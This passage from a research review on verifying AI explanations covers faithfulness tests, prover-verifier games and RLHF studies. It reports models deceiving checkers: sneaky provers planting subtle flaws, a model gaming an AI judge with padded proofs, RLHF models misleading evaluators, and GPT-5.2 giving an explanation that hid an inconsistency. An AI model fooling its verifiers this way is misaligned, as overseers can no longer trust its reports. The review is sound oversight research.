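Seeing how a model computed an answer doesn't establish that the answer is right. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and several other symptoms, and asked the model which further symptom to look for. It suggested visual disturbances. The model had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned, and when the researchers suppressed these features, it suggested asking about decreased appetite instead. The experiment shows why the model suggested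 visual disturbances, but not whether that was the best symptom to ask about, which is a medical question. A mistaken diagnosis could have been just as easy to trace. The researchers warn against using the example to justify trusting a model's medical answers without human experts.

### Can a model's account of itself be trusted?

The addition example might suggest that models' accounts of their own reasoning are worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that they are not. Their test rests on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer to predict what the model will do in similar cases. One model answers a question, for instance whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first one's answer about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without it. If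 A₁ is the share of correct predictions with explanations and A₀ the share without, the normalized simulatability gain is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, the gain is 10/30, so they have removed a third of the errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics. Explanations improved predictions for every model, by 11 to 37 percent. But 5 to 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the second case wrong.

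In one of these, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Checking for correctness could not have exposed this inconsistency, because people disagree about which choice is right and the stated principle is respectable. The gain was lowest on moral dilemmas of this kind, averaging 6 percent.

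It is debatable how much of the gain comes from self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations did better in every model family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the Claude models, for example, the gain was 30.2 percent with their own explanations and 28.0 percent with other models' explanations. Most of the predictors' gain therefore came from sensible rationales that another model could have supplied, though the small remainder is evidence that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

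Training may increase this self-knowledge. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used existing tools for studying a model's internals to produce correct descriptions, then trained models to give the same descriptions in words. The models learned to describe what a feature represents, how the output changes when someone alters part of the internal activity, and which input words an answer depends on. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 for describing features of the original that it had not seen in training. Looking up the most similar known feature scored 58.5, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 74 at best. Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77, which suggests the advantage comes from similar internals rather than from being the same model.

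*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains a model to write reasoning that lets a simulator predict its answers. One of the prompts tells the model to include everything that could matter, because a simulator will read the reasoning and have to predict the model's answer to an altered question.

These results counter the claim that faithful explanations are impossible, but they don't show a reader how to recognise one. Mayne and colleagues had to compare each explanation with the model's behaviour in other cases, and they caution that an average over those cases may not be enough where safety requires a worst-case guarantee. Li and colleagues needed access to the model's internals, and a model trained on their tools' output will also learn the tools' mistakes.

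### Proof that a particular model produced the answer

People who use a model on someone else's computers may also doubt that the answer came from that model. *NanoZK* (2026) lists ways a provider could cheat, such as running a cheaper model, returning stored outputs or sending an output the advertised computation did not produce. Some researchers use cryptography to rule out such cheating.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the provider publishes the model's design and a commitment to its weights, the numbers set by training. The commitment fixes the weights without revealing them. With every output, the provider sends a proof that the committed weights, run on the user's input, produce exactly that output. The proof is "zero-knowledge", meaning it reveals nothing else about the weights.

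Such a proof system has its own completeness and soundness, but they apply to the claim that a particular model produced a particular output. If a model answers that Shawna's father is 75, a valid proof confirms that the model gave that answer. It doesn't show that the answer is right or give reasons for it. Researchers in this area call a provider's computation "faithful" if it matches the commitment, which is a different property from the faithfulness of an explanation. The provider may also have committed to a bad model. The attack in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, for example, uses weights that are trivial to compute with.

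In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for reward models. They state that it does not prove that a reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned. For models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, producing a proof took 50 to 206 seconds and checking one took 2 to 5 seconds. They consider these times suitable for audits and delayed payments. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) applies the idea to commercial language-model services.

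### Shorter proofs from knowledge of the internals

Understanding a network can also make it easier to prove things about its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small networks to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks averaged 99.92 percent accuracy. The researchers then looked for short proofs that a network's accuracy is at least a given figure.

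The obvious way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how the network works, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and for a large network it would take too long to be practical.

Gross and colleagues therefore worked out how the networks do the task. One part of the network distributes attention among the four numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much as it would give a number one smaller, so most of the attention goes to the largest. Another part copies whatever receives the attention to the output. The researchers also proved that a network of this design is right about an input if it is right about the simpler inputs that have the same largest and last numbers and contain at most one other number from the original. A proof using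 this result takes about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3 percent across the 151 networks. An even shorter proof takes 2²¹ operations and guarantees 70.2 percent.

A reader can accept the guarantee without trusting the researchers' account of the network, because the proof assumes that whatever the account leaves unexplained reduces accuracy as much as possible. A poor account therefore weakens the guarantee but cannot make it false. However, the guarantee covers accuracy over all inputs, so a user cannot tell from it whether a particular answer is wrong.

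The strength of the guarantee is therefore a test of the explanation. Gross and colleagues found that, for proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that their simplified description fitted better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a general way to grade explanations of how networks work. A program takes the weights and the explanation and returns the best worst-case bound that the explanation supports. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used the method to compare two explanations of networks that had learned a kind of abstract arithmetic. In one example, a proof based on one explanation guaranteed 100 percent accuracy, while a proof based on the other gave no guarantee.

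The method is hard to use on larger networks mainly because each simplification of a network introduces a small error, and a proof must assume that all these errors combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified several connected parts of a network separately, the proof had to allow for an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

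Researchers also had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to construct a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down the activity in all of a network's layers into a single set of features. In tests on small language models, including one with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds within single layers but not for a whole model, because interactions between features made the errors too large.

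Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, does this for simple, untrained networks. Its method estimates their average output from the weights, which is more efficient than running them on a random sample of inputs. But an estimate can be too high or too low, so a verifier who relies on one loses the soundness that the proofs provided.

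## Can models be trained to write checkable explanations?

Rewarding a model for clear reasoning, as Yu and colleagues did, makes its solutions easier to follow. But checkability also requires a verifier that rejects wrong solutions even when they are convincing. The main way to get one is to train a prover and a verifier against each other.

### The first prover-verifier games

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains two neural networks together on yes-or-no questions. The verifier is trained to answer correctly, and the prover is trained to make the verifier answer yes, whatever the correct answer is. Their objectives align when the correct answer is yes, which favours completeness, and conflict when it is no, which favours soundness.

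The outcome depends on which network commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can exploit anything in the prover's messages that separates true claims from false ones. Under the penalties that Anil and colleagues used, the prover then loses more on false claims than it gains on true ones, so its best strategy is to send uninformative messages. If the verifier sees the question before choosing a strategy, it can adopt "always yes" or "always no", whichever is right for that question, and ignore the prover. If both commit at once, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores every message, because neither can do better by changing its strategy alone.

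For the game to work, the verifier must commit to a rule before the question appears, and the prover must then respond to that rule as well as it can. The game is in a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier when neither player could gain by changing strategy, given that the prover will always respond to the verifier's choice. Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier has a complete and sound rule available, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the verifier uses such a rule.

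Researchers tried the idea on small images made of red and blue squares, each containing one plus sign. The verifier could see only part of an image, and the prover, which always claimed that the plus was blue, sent a message about where to look. After training, the prover sent the position of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise, it sent the position of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier rejected it.

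A verifier can be accurate during training without being sound, because it may only have learned to recognise a pattern in the prover's messages that gives false claims away. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. In a separate test, they optimised the messages directly. The verifier still rejected nearly all false claims, whereas one trained only with a cooperative prover accepted all of them.

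### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to language models and to questions with many possible answers. They used a well-known collection of school mathematics problems, enlarged with 100,000 problems that ChatGPT had generated. Half of the problems were for training the prover and half for the verifier. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The verifier, a small language model, learns to predict whether solutions are right, from a mixture with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
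2. The prover, a much larger model, writes new solutions. Its instructions assign it a helpful or a sneaky role, and the sneaky instructions ask for a subtle flaw that changes the answer. The helpful role earns rewards for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky role for wrong solutions that it scores highly.
3. Solutions from both roles go into the verifier's training data, and the next round starts with fresh copies of the two original models.

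If a trick fools the verifier in one round, the next verifier is trained on examples of it labelled as wrong, so the prover has to find a different one.

The verifier learns from pairs. Let z₊ be a right solution and z₋ a wrong solution to the same problem x, and let V be the verifier's score, which can be any number. Training minimises the average of

−log σ(V(x, z₊) − V(x, z₋)) + λV(x, z)²,

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the right solution scores 2 points higher than the wrong one, the first term is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the first term is 2.13. The second term, with a weight λ, keeps the scores centred near zero.

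To calculate the prover's reward, Kirchner and colleagues compare each solution's score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution that scores above average earns the difference if its correctness fits the role, and loses the difference if it doesn't. Any other solution gets −1. For a batch of four, the rewards might be:

| Final answer | Score minus average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
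|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −2.5 | −1 | −1 |

A right but unconvincing solution therefore earns the helpful prover no more than a wrong and unconvincing one.

### What the theorem guarantees

Kirchner and colleagues connect an idealised version of this game to their definitions of completeness and soundness. Let h(x) be the helpful prover's solution and s(x) the sneaky prover's, and let v be a score between 0 and 1. The verifier maximises

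R_V = −½ E[l(v(x, h(x)), correct(x, h(x)))] − ½ E[l(v(x, s(x)), correct(x, s(x)))],

where E is the average over problems and l is a penalty that is zero only if the score matches the truth. The prover maximises

R_P = ½ E[r(v(x, h(x)), correct(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − correct(x, s(x)))].

The second argument of r is 1 if the solution fits the role and 0 if it doesn't. The theorem requires r to be higher for any solution that fits the role than for any that doesn't, and to increase with the score among solutions that fit. Under these conditions, the theorem states that the players are in a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier if and only if completeness and soundness hold.

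One direction of the proof is easy. If the verifier is complete and sound, its penalty is zero and the helpful prover already gets the maximum score. The sneaky prover can't do better by changing its strategy either, because every wrong solution scores 0 and a right one would earn even less.

For the other direction, suppose the game is in equilibrium. The verifier moves first and could have chosen to judge every solution perfectly, so its penalty must be zero. If it would still give some wrong solution a positive score, the sneaky prover could gain by submitting that solution, so the game wouldn't be in equilibrium. Similarly, if the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could gain by switching to a correct solution.

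Several of these assumptions fail in practice. A real model can't produce every possible function from problems to solutions, and it writes different solutions to the same problem at different times. Training isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium, and Kirchner and colleagues aim only for an approximate, local one. The proof also assumes that a perfect verifier is available, but a small model may not be able to become one. And since a perfect verifier might solve every problem itself, equilibrium need not make explanations easier to follow.

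The reward in the experiments breaks the theorem's conditions too. In the table, the helpful prover gets a higher reward for a fairly convincing wrong solution (−0.5) than for an unconvincing right one (−1). Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that follows the conditions more closely, but it worked worse. They suspect that the two roles drifted into different styles, so the verifier could sort solutions by style without learning what makes them right. A very small model could tell the roles apart throughout that training, but with the reward in the table, it could do little better than guess by the last round.

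*Neural Interactive Proofs* shows that Anil and colleagues' original theorem also relies on restricting provers to always sending the same message for a given question and verifiers to mixing fixed rules. Without these restrictions, there are problems for which an equilibrium need not be a valid proof system, and vice versa. The paper restores the connection by letting the players exchange several messages and by penalising the verifier for its worst case instead of its average, but worst cases are harder to train on.

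### What training did to the explanations

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiments, training the verifier from scratch had taken about a thousandth as much computation as training the prover. For comparison, they trained another copy of the prover solely to give correct answers.

That copy became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. To measure the effect, the researchers asked 75 paid judges to decide whether solutions were valid, with 45 seconds for each and no calculators or scratch paper. The judges made 15,983 judgments, and the researchers excluded four judges who did no better than chance. According to OpenAI, the judges made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the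 model couldn't solve reliably, where a check is most useful.

Training with the verifier avoided this. In later rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and judges became faster and more accurate at assessing its solutions. By the end, judges did about as well as they had with the original model's solutions, so the training improved the prover's accuracy but left its solutions about as legible as they had been at the start.

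The solutions about Shawna's father show how the style changed. The original model calculated Shawna's age and her father's in two short lines. After five rounds of training, the prover restated that Aliya is 3, worked out Shawna's age, and then used it to find her father's. A hurried reader can compare each line with the question.

The verifiers also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against each verifier, using three different rewards. After the initial round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers trained with a hundredth of the prover's computation. Verifiers trained with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4.

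Much smaller and much larger verifiers gave poor results. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable, and one solution to the Shawna problem was a long, repetitive text that gave her father's age as 385. A verifier of the prover's own size did not become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier can be too weak to check anything, or so similar to the prover that the sneaky prover can predict its mistakes. They add that poorly chosen training settings could also have caused the poor results.

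### Does legibility to a small model carry over to people?

No human judgments went into the training, so the improvement in the judges' accuracy is good evidence that a small model can partly stand in for a person. The evidence is limited because most judges could have solved these school problems themselves with more time, and because the study left out problems for which the model had produced only right or only wrong solutions. The study shows that training can make a solution quicker to check, but it doesn't test readers who could not have found the answer themselves.

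Kirchner and colleagues also report that people found the sneaky prover's later solutions harder to judge. In an early solution to a problem about how many glasses of lemonade a boy has left after a sale, the model speculated about the boy's relatives and about fate. In a later problem, two friends split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, and each gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution's only mistake is giving 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. Because of it, the answer comes out as 4 gallons and $100 per friend, when they need 3 gallons and owe $75 each.

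The human evidence on sneaky solutions comes from a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed. It had only ten judges, who had a minute for each solution. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have learned or become tired. Fatigue alone could produce the reported fall in accuracy. The paper's abstract reports this result alongside the main study's without the warning. The human data on the equal-sized verifier come from the same pilot.

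The pilot also included a simpler kind of training, in which the prover had no assigned role and its only reward was the verifier's score. This made verifiers more robust in some respects, but the judges' accuracy did not change significantly. If that result holds up, a verifier can become harder to fool without the explanations becoming easier for people to check.

Legibility seems to carry over from one small model to another. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded whether they could finish the problem. Twelve stronger models ranked in nearly the same order of helpfulness for two small models from different companies, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The helpfulness scores also partly predicted whether weak models could verify the reasoning, though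 less well for factual questions than for mathematics and logic. The study did not test human readers.

This kind of training also produces a model that is good at writing convincing wrong explanations. *Neural Interactive Proofs* warns that a prover practiced in misleading a verifier could also manipulate people. Kirchner and colleagues think such a model could help train other models to find flaws.

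### The legibility tax and the translator

The helpful prover was less accurate than the copy trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the helpful prover's accuracy improved half as much as the other copy's, and Kim and Lee give the two accuracies as about 60 and 80 percent.

The tax may arise partly because the prover's chain of thought was also its explanation, so the same text had to help the prover find the answer and help the verifier check it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested leaving the chain of thought alone and training another model to turn it into a readable proof. They thought this might also be safer, because training pressure on the chain of thought could teach a model to hide its intentions.

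Kim and Lee tested this idea with their solver and translator. They trained the solver only for correctness, froze it, and then rewarded the translator for convincing a small verifier while keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky translator saw the correct answer as well as the solver's solution and had to argue for a different answer. Kim and Lee also proved that the game is in equilibrium if and only if the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound, a result like the earlier theorem.

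The solver and translators were copies of Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, and the verifier was the even smaller Qwen2-1.5B. On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the results were:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older game | 22.3% |

The translator gave the same answer as the solver 99.8 percent of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. But a translator that copied the solver's text word for word would have had no tax, so a small tax doesn't show that the translations are easier to check. No people tested whether they are. Kim and Lee report that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and that the translations became shorter and better organised.

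One of the paper's examples suggests that shorter explanations aren't always easier to check. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The trained translator calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives the answer as 168, leaving out the step 42 + 126 = 168. The sneaky translator does the same calculation and gives the answer as 126, which is wrong but follows from the line before it. A reader has to supply the missing addition to see that the trained translator's answer is right.

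The low accuracy of the older game is also hard to interpret. Kim and Lee's version used different models, prompts and training methods from the original, and its prover wrote its proof without first producing a chain of thought. They acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the tax. The gap between 22.3 and 57.0 percent is much wider than in the original experiment.

The translator is told to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, as it was 43 percent of the time in this experiment. When the answer is wrong, the translator in the idealised game has the same task as the sneaky translator, which is to convince the verifier of something false. The reward in the experiments partly corrects for this by penalising a translation of a wrong answer for scoring above average. But an unconvincing translation gets −2, and with four translations per problem, the penalty for a convincing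 one can't exceed about 1.7. The translator therefore still gets a higher reward for making wrong answers look fairly convincing. This would do no harm if the verifier were perfectly sound, but an imperfect verifier will sometimes accept a convincing wrong answer and pass it on to the user.

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, also separated the two aims, using newer models. They cut off a model's reasoning partway and gave the first part to three other models of similar size. The reward depended on how often those models reached the same answer as the first. For Qwen3-14B, this reward alone lowered average accuracy on four sets of reasoning problems from 51.3 to 48.1 percent. Adding a reward for correctness raised it only to 49.8 percent, because the two rewards competed. Teaching correctness in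 a separate stage instead, which trained the model only on its final answers, brought accuracy to 53.0 percent, one point below a model trained for correctness alone. An AI model also judged the resulting reasoning to be clearer. This method improves legibility but doesn't address soundness, because it has no sneaky role and the first model earns a full reward when the others agree with it on a wrong answer.

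### Harder tasks, and problems without known answers

Kirchner and colleagues needed the correct answer to every training problem, both to label solutions for the verifier and to reward the prover. They expect the method to be less useful where correct answers are expensive or impossible to collect, unless what the models learn from problems with known answers carries over to problems without them. They trained on only one kind of problem and did not test whether it does.

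Computer code is a harder case, but researchers can still label programs as correct or incorrect by running them on test cases. *Neural Interactive Proofs* trained GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier for eight rounds. The verifier had to decide whether Python programs did what their descriptions required. Half the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Every version of the game improved on a verifier trained alone, and accuracy improved most, by about 11 percent, when the verifier could question one or two provers. Some of this advantage may have come from a weak comparison, since a change to the training procedure also made the lone verifier much more accurate.

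A mathematical proof has no final number to compare with a known answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 competition problems and had experts score a sample of model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score. The reward for the prediction was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the predicted score and s the expert's, so the verifier could get the full reward by correctly predicting a low score and inventing faults to justify it. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the faults were real and included its rating in the verifier's reward. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but it came from the same model whose ratings the verifier was trained to raise.

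The proof writer received rewards for good proofs and for assessing its proofs accurately. Without the reward for self-assessment, it tended to label its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find faults.

In the last two rounds, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with an automatic procedure. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and other runs checked the faults it reported. If enough reports with the lowest score held up, the proof got that score. If no report of a fault held up, the proof counted as correct. They found that these labels agreed well with expert judgment. But the procedure can't detect a kind of error that the verifier always misses, so its labels would train the next verifier to accept proofs containing that error.

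The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, in which the best human score was 90. Experts were able to check and grade its proofs. But this wasn't a test of training for legibility, because the same model wrote and checked the proofs, nobody measured how easily people could follow them, and the training had no sneaky prover.

A prover can learn to deceive even when it isn't trained to play a sneaky role. MiniMax's *MaxProof* (2026) describes an earlier training run in which the company rewarded a model for proofs that a single AI judge approved. The scores rose, but the share of proofs that the judge rated highly and an independent scorer rated as poor also rose from 2.9 to 8.0 percent. The proofs nearly tripled in length, and most acquired headings such as "Step 1" and "Verification". At difficult points, the model wrote phrases like "it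 can be shown" instead of an argument.

For its next model, MiniMax used several judges and took their lowest score, so a proof had to satisfy all of them. Another model first rewrote every proof in a standard format to keep the judges from rewarding style. The company decided that avoiding false acceptances mattered more for stable training than the judges' average accuracy, even if it meant rejecting more good proofs. The extra checks also made training noticeably slower.

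## Do explanations become easier to check as models improve?

Most training does not use a sneaky prover. Developers usually reward a model for correct answers or for answers that people prefer. Yu and colleagues found that rewarding only the answer can leave the reasoning vague. Other studies, which measured whether readers can use a model's explanations to tell right answers from wrong ones, suggest that training makes explanations of right answers more convincing, and often explanations of wrong answers too. In that case, a better model makes fewer mistakes, but they can be harder to catch.

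### Training on human approval

Early evidence came from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce output that people rate highly. Because human ratings are expensive, training usually uses an automatic reward as a substitute.

The researchers trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and to argue for its choice. They trained another to write computer programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had judged programs mainly by running a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the second model for passing the two simplest tests. They then asked 45 evaluators to judge the models' output, allowing three minutes for each passage question or ten for each program.

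| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but evaluators approved their output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In one case, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase.

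The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its fabricated evidence was more plausible. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed 26.8 percent of the benchmark's full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but its mistake was easier to find.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. The models were small and dated from 2023, and evaluators had only three minutes to check an argument against a long passage, so the rates could be quite different for current models and readers with more time.

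### A balanced score

Comparing explanations from different models is harder, because a reader who accepts everything does well whenever the model is accurate. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score that doesn't reward accepting everything.

A rater, which can be a person or a language model, first judges an answer without seeing the explanation. A rater then judges it with the explanation. Let G be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let c₀ be 1 if the judgment without the explanation was correct, and c_j be 1 if the judgment with it was correct. The values of G and c₀ divide the answers into four groups, and the score is the mean accuracy across the groups:

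v_bal = ¼ × Σ E[c_j | G = g, c₀ = c], summed over g = 0, 1 and c = 0, 1,

where E is the average within a group. A rater who accepts every explained answer scores 1 in the two groups of right answers and 0 in the two groups of wrong answers, so v_bal is 0.5. It is also 0.5 for a rater who rejects everything, and for one who ignores the explanation and repeats the first judgment. To score 1, a rater must correct every earlier mistake without making any new ones.

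In the main experiments, three small commercial models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) rated seven models on five benchmarks, with 200 questions from each. Two benchmarks cover mathematics (GSM8K for school problems and MATH500 for competition problems). The other three (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA) test factual knowledge.

### What training does to right and wrong answers

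Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through their training. After learning to predict text, each model learned to imitate good answers, then to produce answers that people or other models preferred, and then went through a final stage. These are the results for Tulu on GSM8K:

| | Text prediction only | After imitation | After preference training | Final model |
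|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 0.324 | 0.659 | 0.822 | 0.882 |
| **Raters' accuracy with explanations** | | | | |
| Wrong answers they had accepted without one | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.602 | 0.656 |
| Wrong answers they had rejected without one | 0.897 | 0.872 | 0.824 | 0.830 |
| Right answers they had rejected without one | 0.633 | 0.872 | 0.889 | 0.897 |
| Right answers they had accepted without one | 0.716 | 0.955 | 0.977 | 0.974 |
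| **Balanced score** | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.823 | 0.839 |

Preference training made wrong answers harder to catch. Raters had accepted some wrong answers when they saw no explanation. Once they saw one, they rejected 71.7% of these answers before the training but only 60.2% after it. The researchers suggest that the training made all explanations more fluent, which removed clues that some were wrong.

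From the first stage to the last, the balanced score rose for both models on all four benchmarks tested, so the paper understates the gains when it describes the score as changing little while accuracy rose. In every case, raters became better at recognising right answers but worse at rejecting wrong answers that they had rejected without seeing an explanation. Results were mixed for wrong answers they had first accepted. In this report's terms, completeness improved, but soundness did not reliably improve.

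The exact figures vary between experiments. In three experiments, the finished Tulu model scored 0.839, 0.788 and 0.757 on GSM8K, and the figure in the first group of wrong answers ranged from 0.656 down to 0.424. The fall from 0.717 to 0.602 is more credible because both figures come from the same experiment, but it is smaller than that range.

The difference between models is larger. On GSM8K, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.760 and 0.804, while the other four, all more accurate, scored between 0.569 and 0.653. DeepSeek-V3 got 95.9 percent of its answers right, but its explanations persuaded raters to accept 74 percent of the wrong answers they had rejected without an explanation.

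One exception is Llama 4 Maverick, which got 90.3 percent on MATH500 and also had the highest balanced score there, 0.833. The questions may also explain part of the general pattern. A model that is right 98 percent of the time gives few wrong answers to judge, and these are probably on the hardest problems. The four groups only roughly account for difficulty.

The number of wrong answers users accept also depends on how many the model gives. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B gave about 22 wrong answers per 100, and raters accepted roughly 5 to 9 of them. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4, so its users would accept fewer wrong answers even if they caught none. For the same reason, the legibility tax can leave users with more errors if making a model checkable lowers its accuracy too much.

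### Nineteen students

To see whether people judge explanations as the models do, Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 university students who had passed a test of mathematics and English. The students judged answers to 40 competition problems, and half of the answers were right. Each student judged eight answers without explanations and eight others with them, and could not use a calculator or scratch paper.

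The students judged answers correctly 83.6 percent of the time without explanations and 80.9 percent with them. The gap is about four judgments out of roughly 150 in each condition, so it is not good evidence that explanations did harm, but there is no sign that they helped either. These students could evidently judge most of the answers without explanations, so they were not the readers who most need checkable ones.

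The small models gained much more on the same 40 problems. When they had to answer immediately, explanations raised their accuracy from 55.0 to 84.8 percent. When they could reason about the explanation first, they reached 90.8 percent. The main experiments did not allow this reasoning, so the same raters could probably have caught more of the errors in those experiments if they had been able to use it.

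The researchers report high agreement between models and students, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 in the settings they chose (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). At that level, the small models are a useful substitute for students, but a student would still judge many cases differently.

### What makes errors easier to see

Rewriting explanations in a better style did not reliably help. Zhu and colleagues had a model put explanations into numbered steps, a professional style or simpler language, without changing the answers. On GSM8K, each rewrite lowered the balanced score for all three models tested, and simplification lowered it most. The effects were mixed on the other benchmarks.

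Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found a similar difficulty in a study of 50 people. They showed participants the same problems in six formats and planted errors in some of the solutions. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats also led them to flag more correct solutions as wrong.

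Making answers sound uncertain didn't help much either. Zhu and colleagues ranked answers by three measures of the model's confidence and hedged the least confident ones. If those measures identified the answers likely to be wrong, the best policy would be to hedge only some answers. In most cases, hedging all of them or none worked best, and the gain was usually below 0.02.

Two methods that brought in new information worked better. In reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares a solution with several alternative solutions to the same problem, notes where they differ, and rewrites the explanation to point out the doubtful steps while keeping the original answer. This raised the balanced score for all three models on both mathematics benchmarks, by 0.024 to 0.083. It had no consistent effect on factual questions, probably because comparing unsupported claims doesn't reveal which are true.

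For factual questions, the researchers used a method called oracle-rephrase. A model lists the claims in an explanation, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) checks each one, and the first model adds a note beside any claim the stronger model judged false or could not verify. This raised scores by 0.026 to 0.086 on the two benchmarks tested.

These gains show that readers can use outside evidence, not that the original explanations were checkable. A note marking a claim as false is another checker's judgment. Anyone who relies on it must trust the stronger model and the model that wrote the note, so both become part of the verifier.

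### Can a weaker model use the reasoning?

Roytburg and colleagues gave small models part of a stronger model's reasoning and had them finish the problem. Their measure, transfer utility, is the small model's average accuracy when a correct chain of thought is cut off at many points, from 2 to 100 percent of its length. For example, if the small model were right 30 percent of the time after a quarter of the reasoning, 50 percent after half, 70 percent after three-quarters and 90 percent after all of it, transfer utility over those four cuts would be 60 percent.

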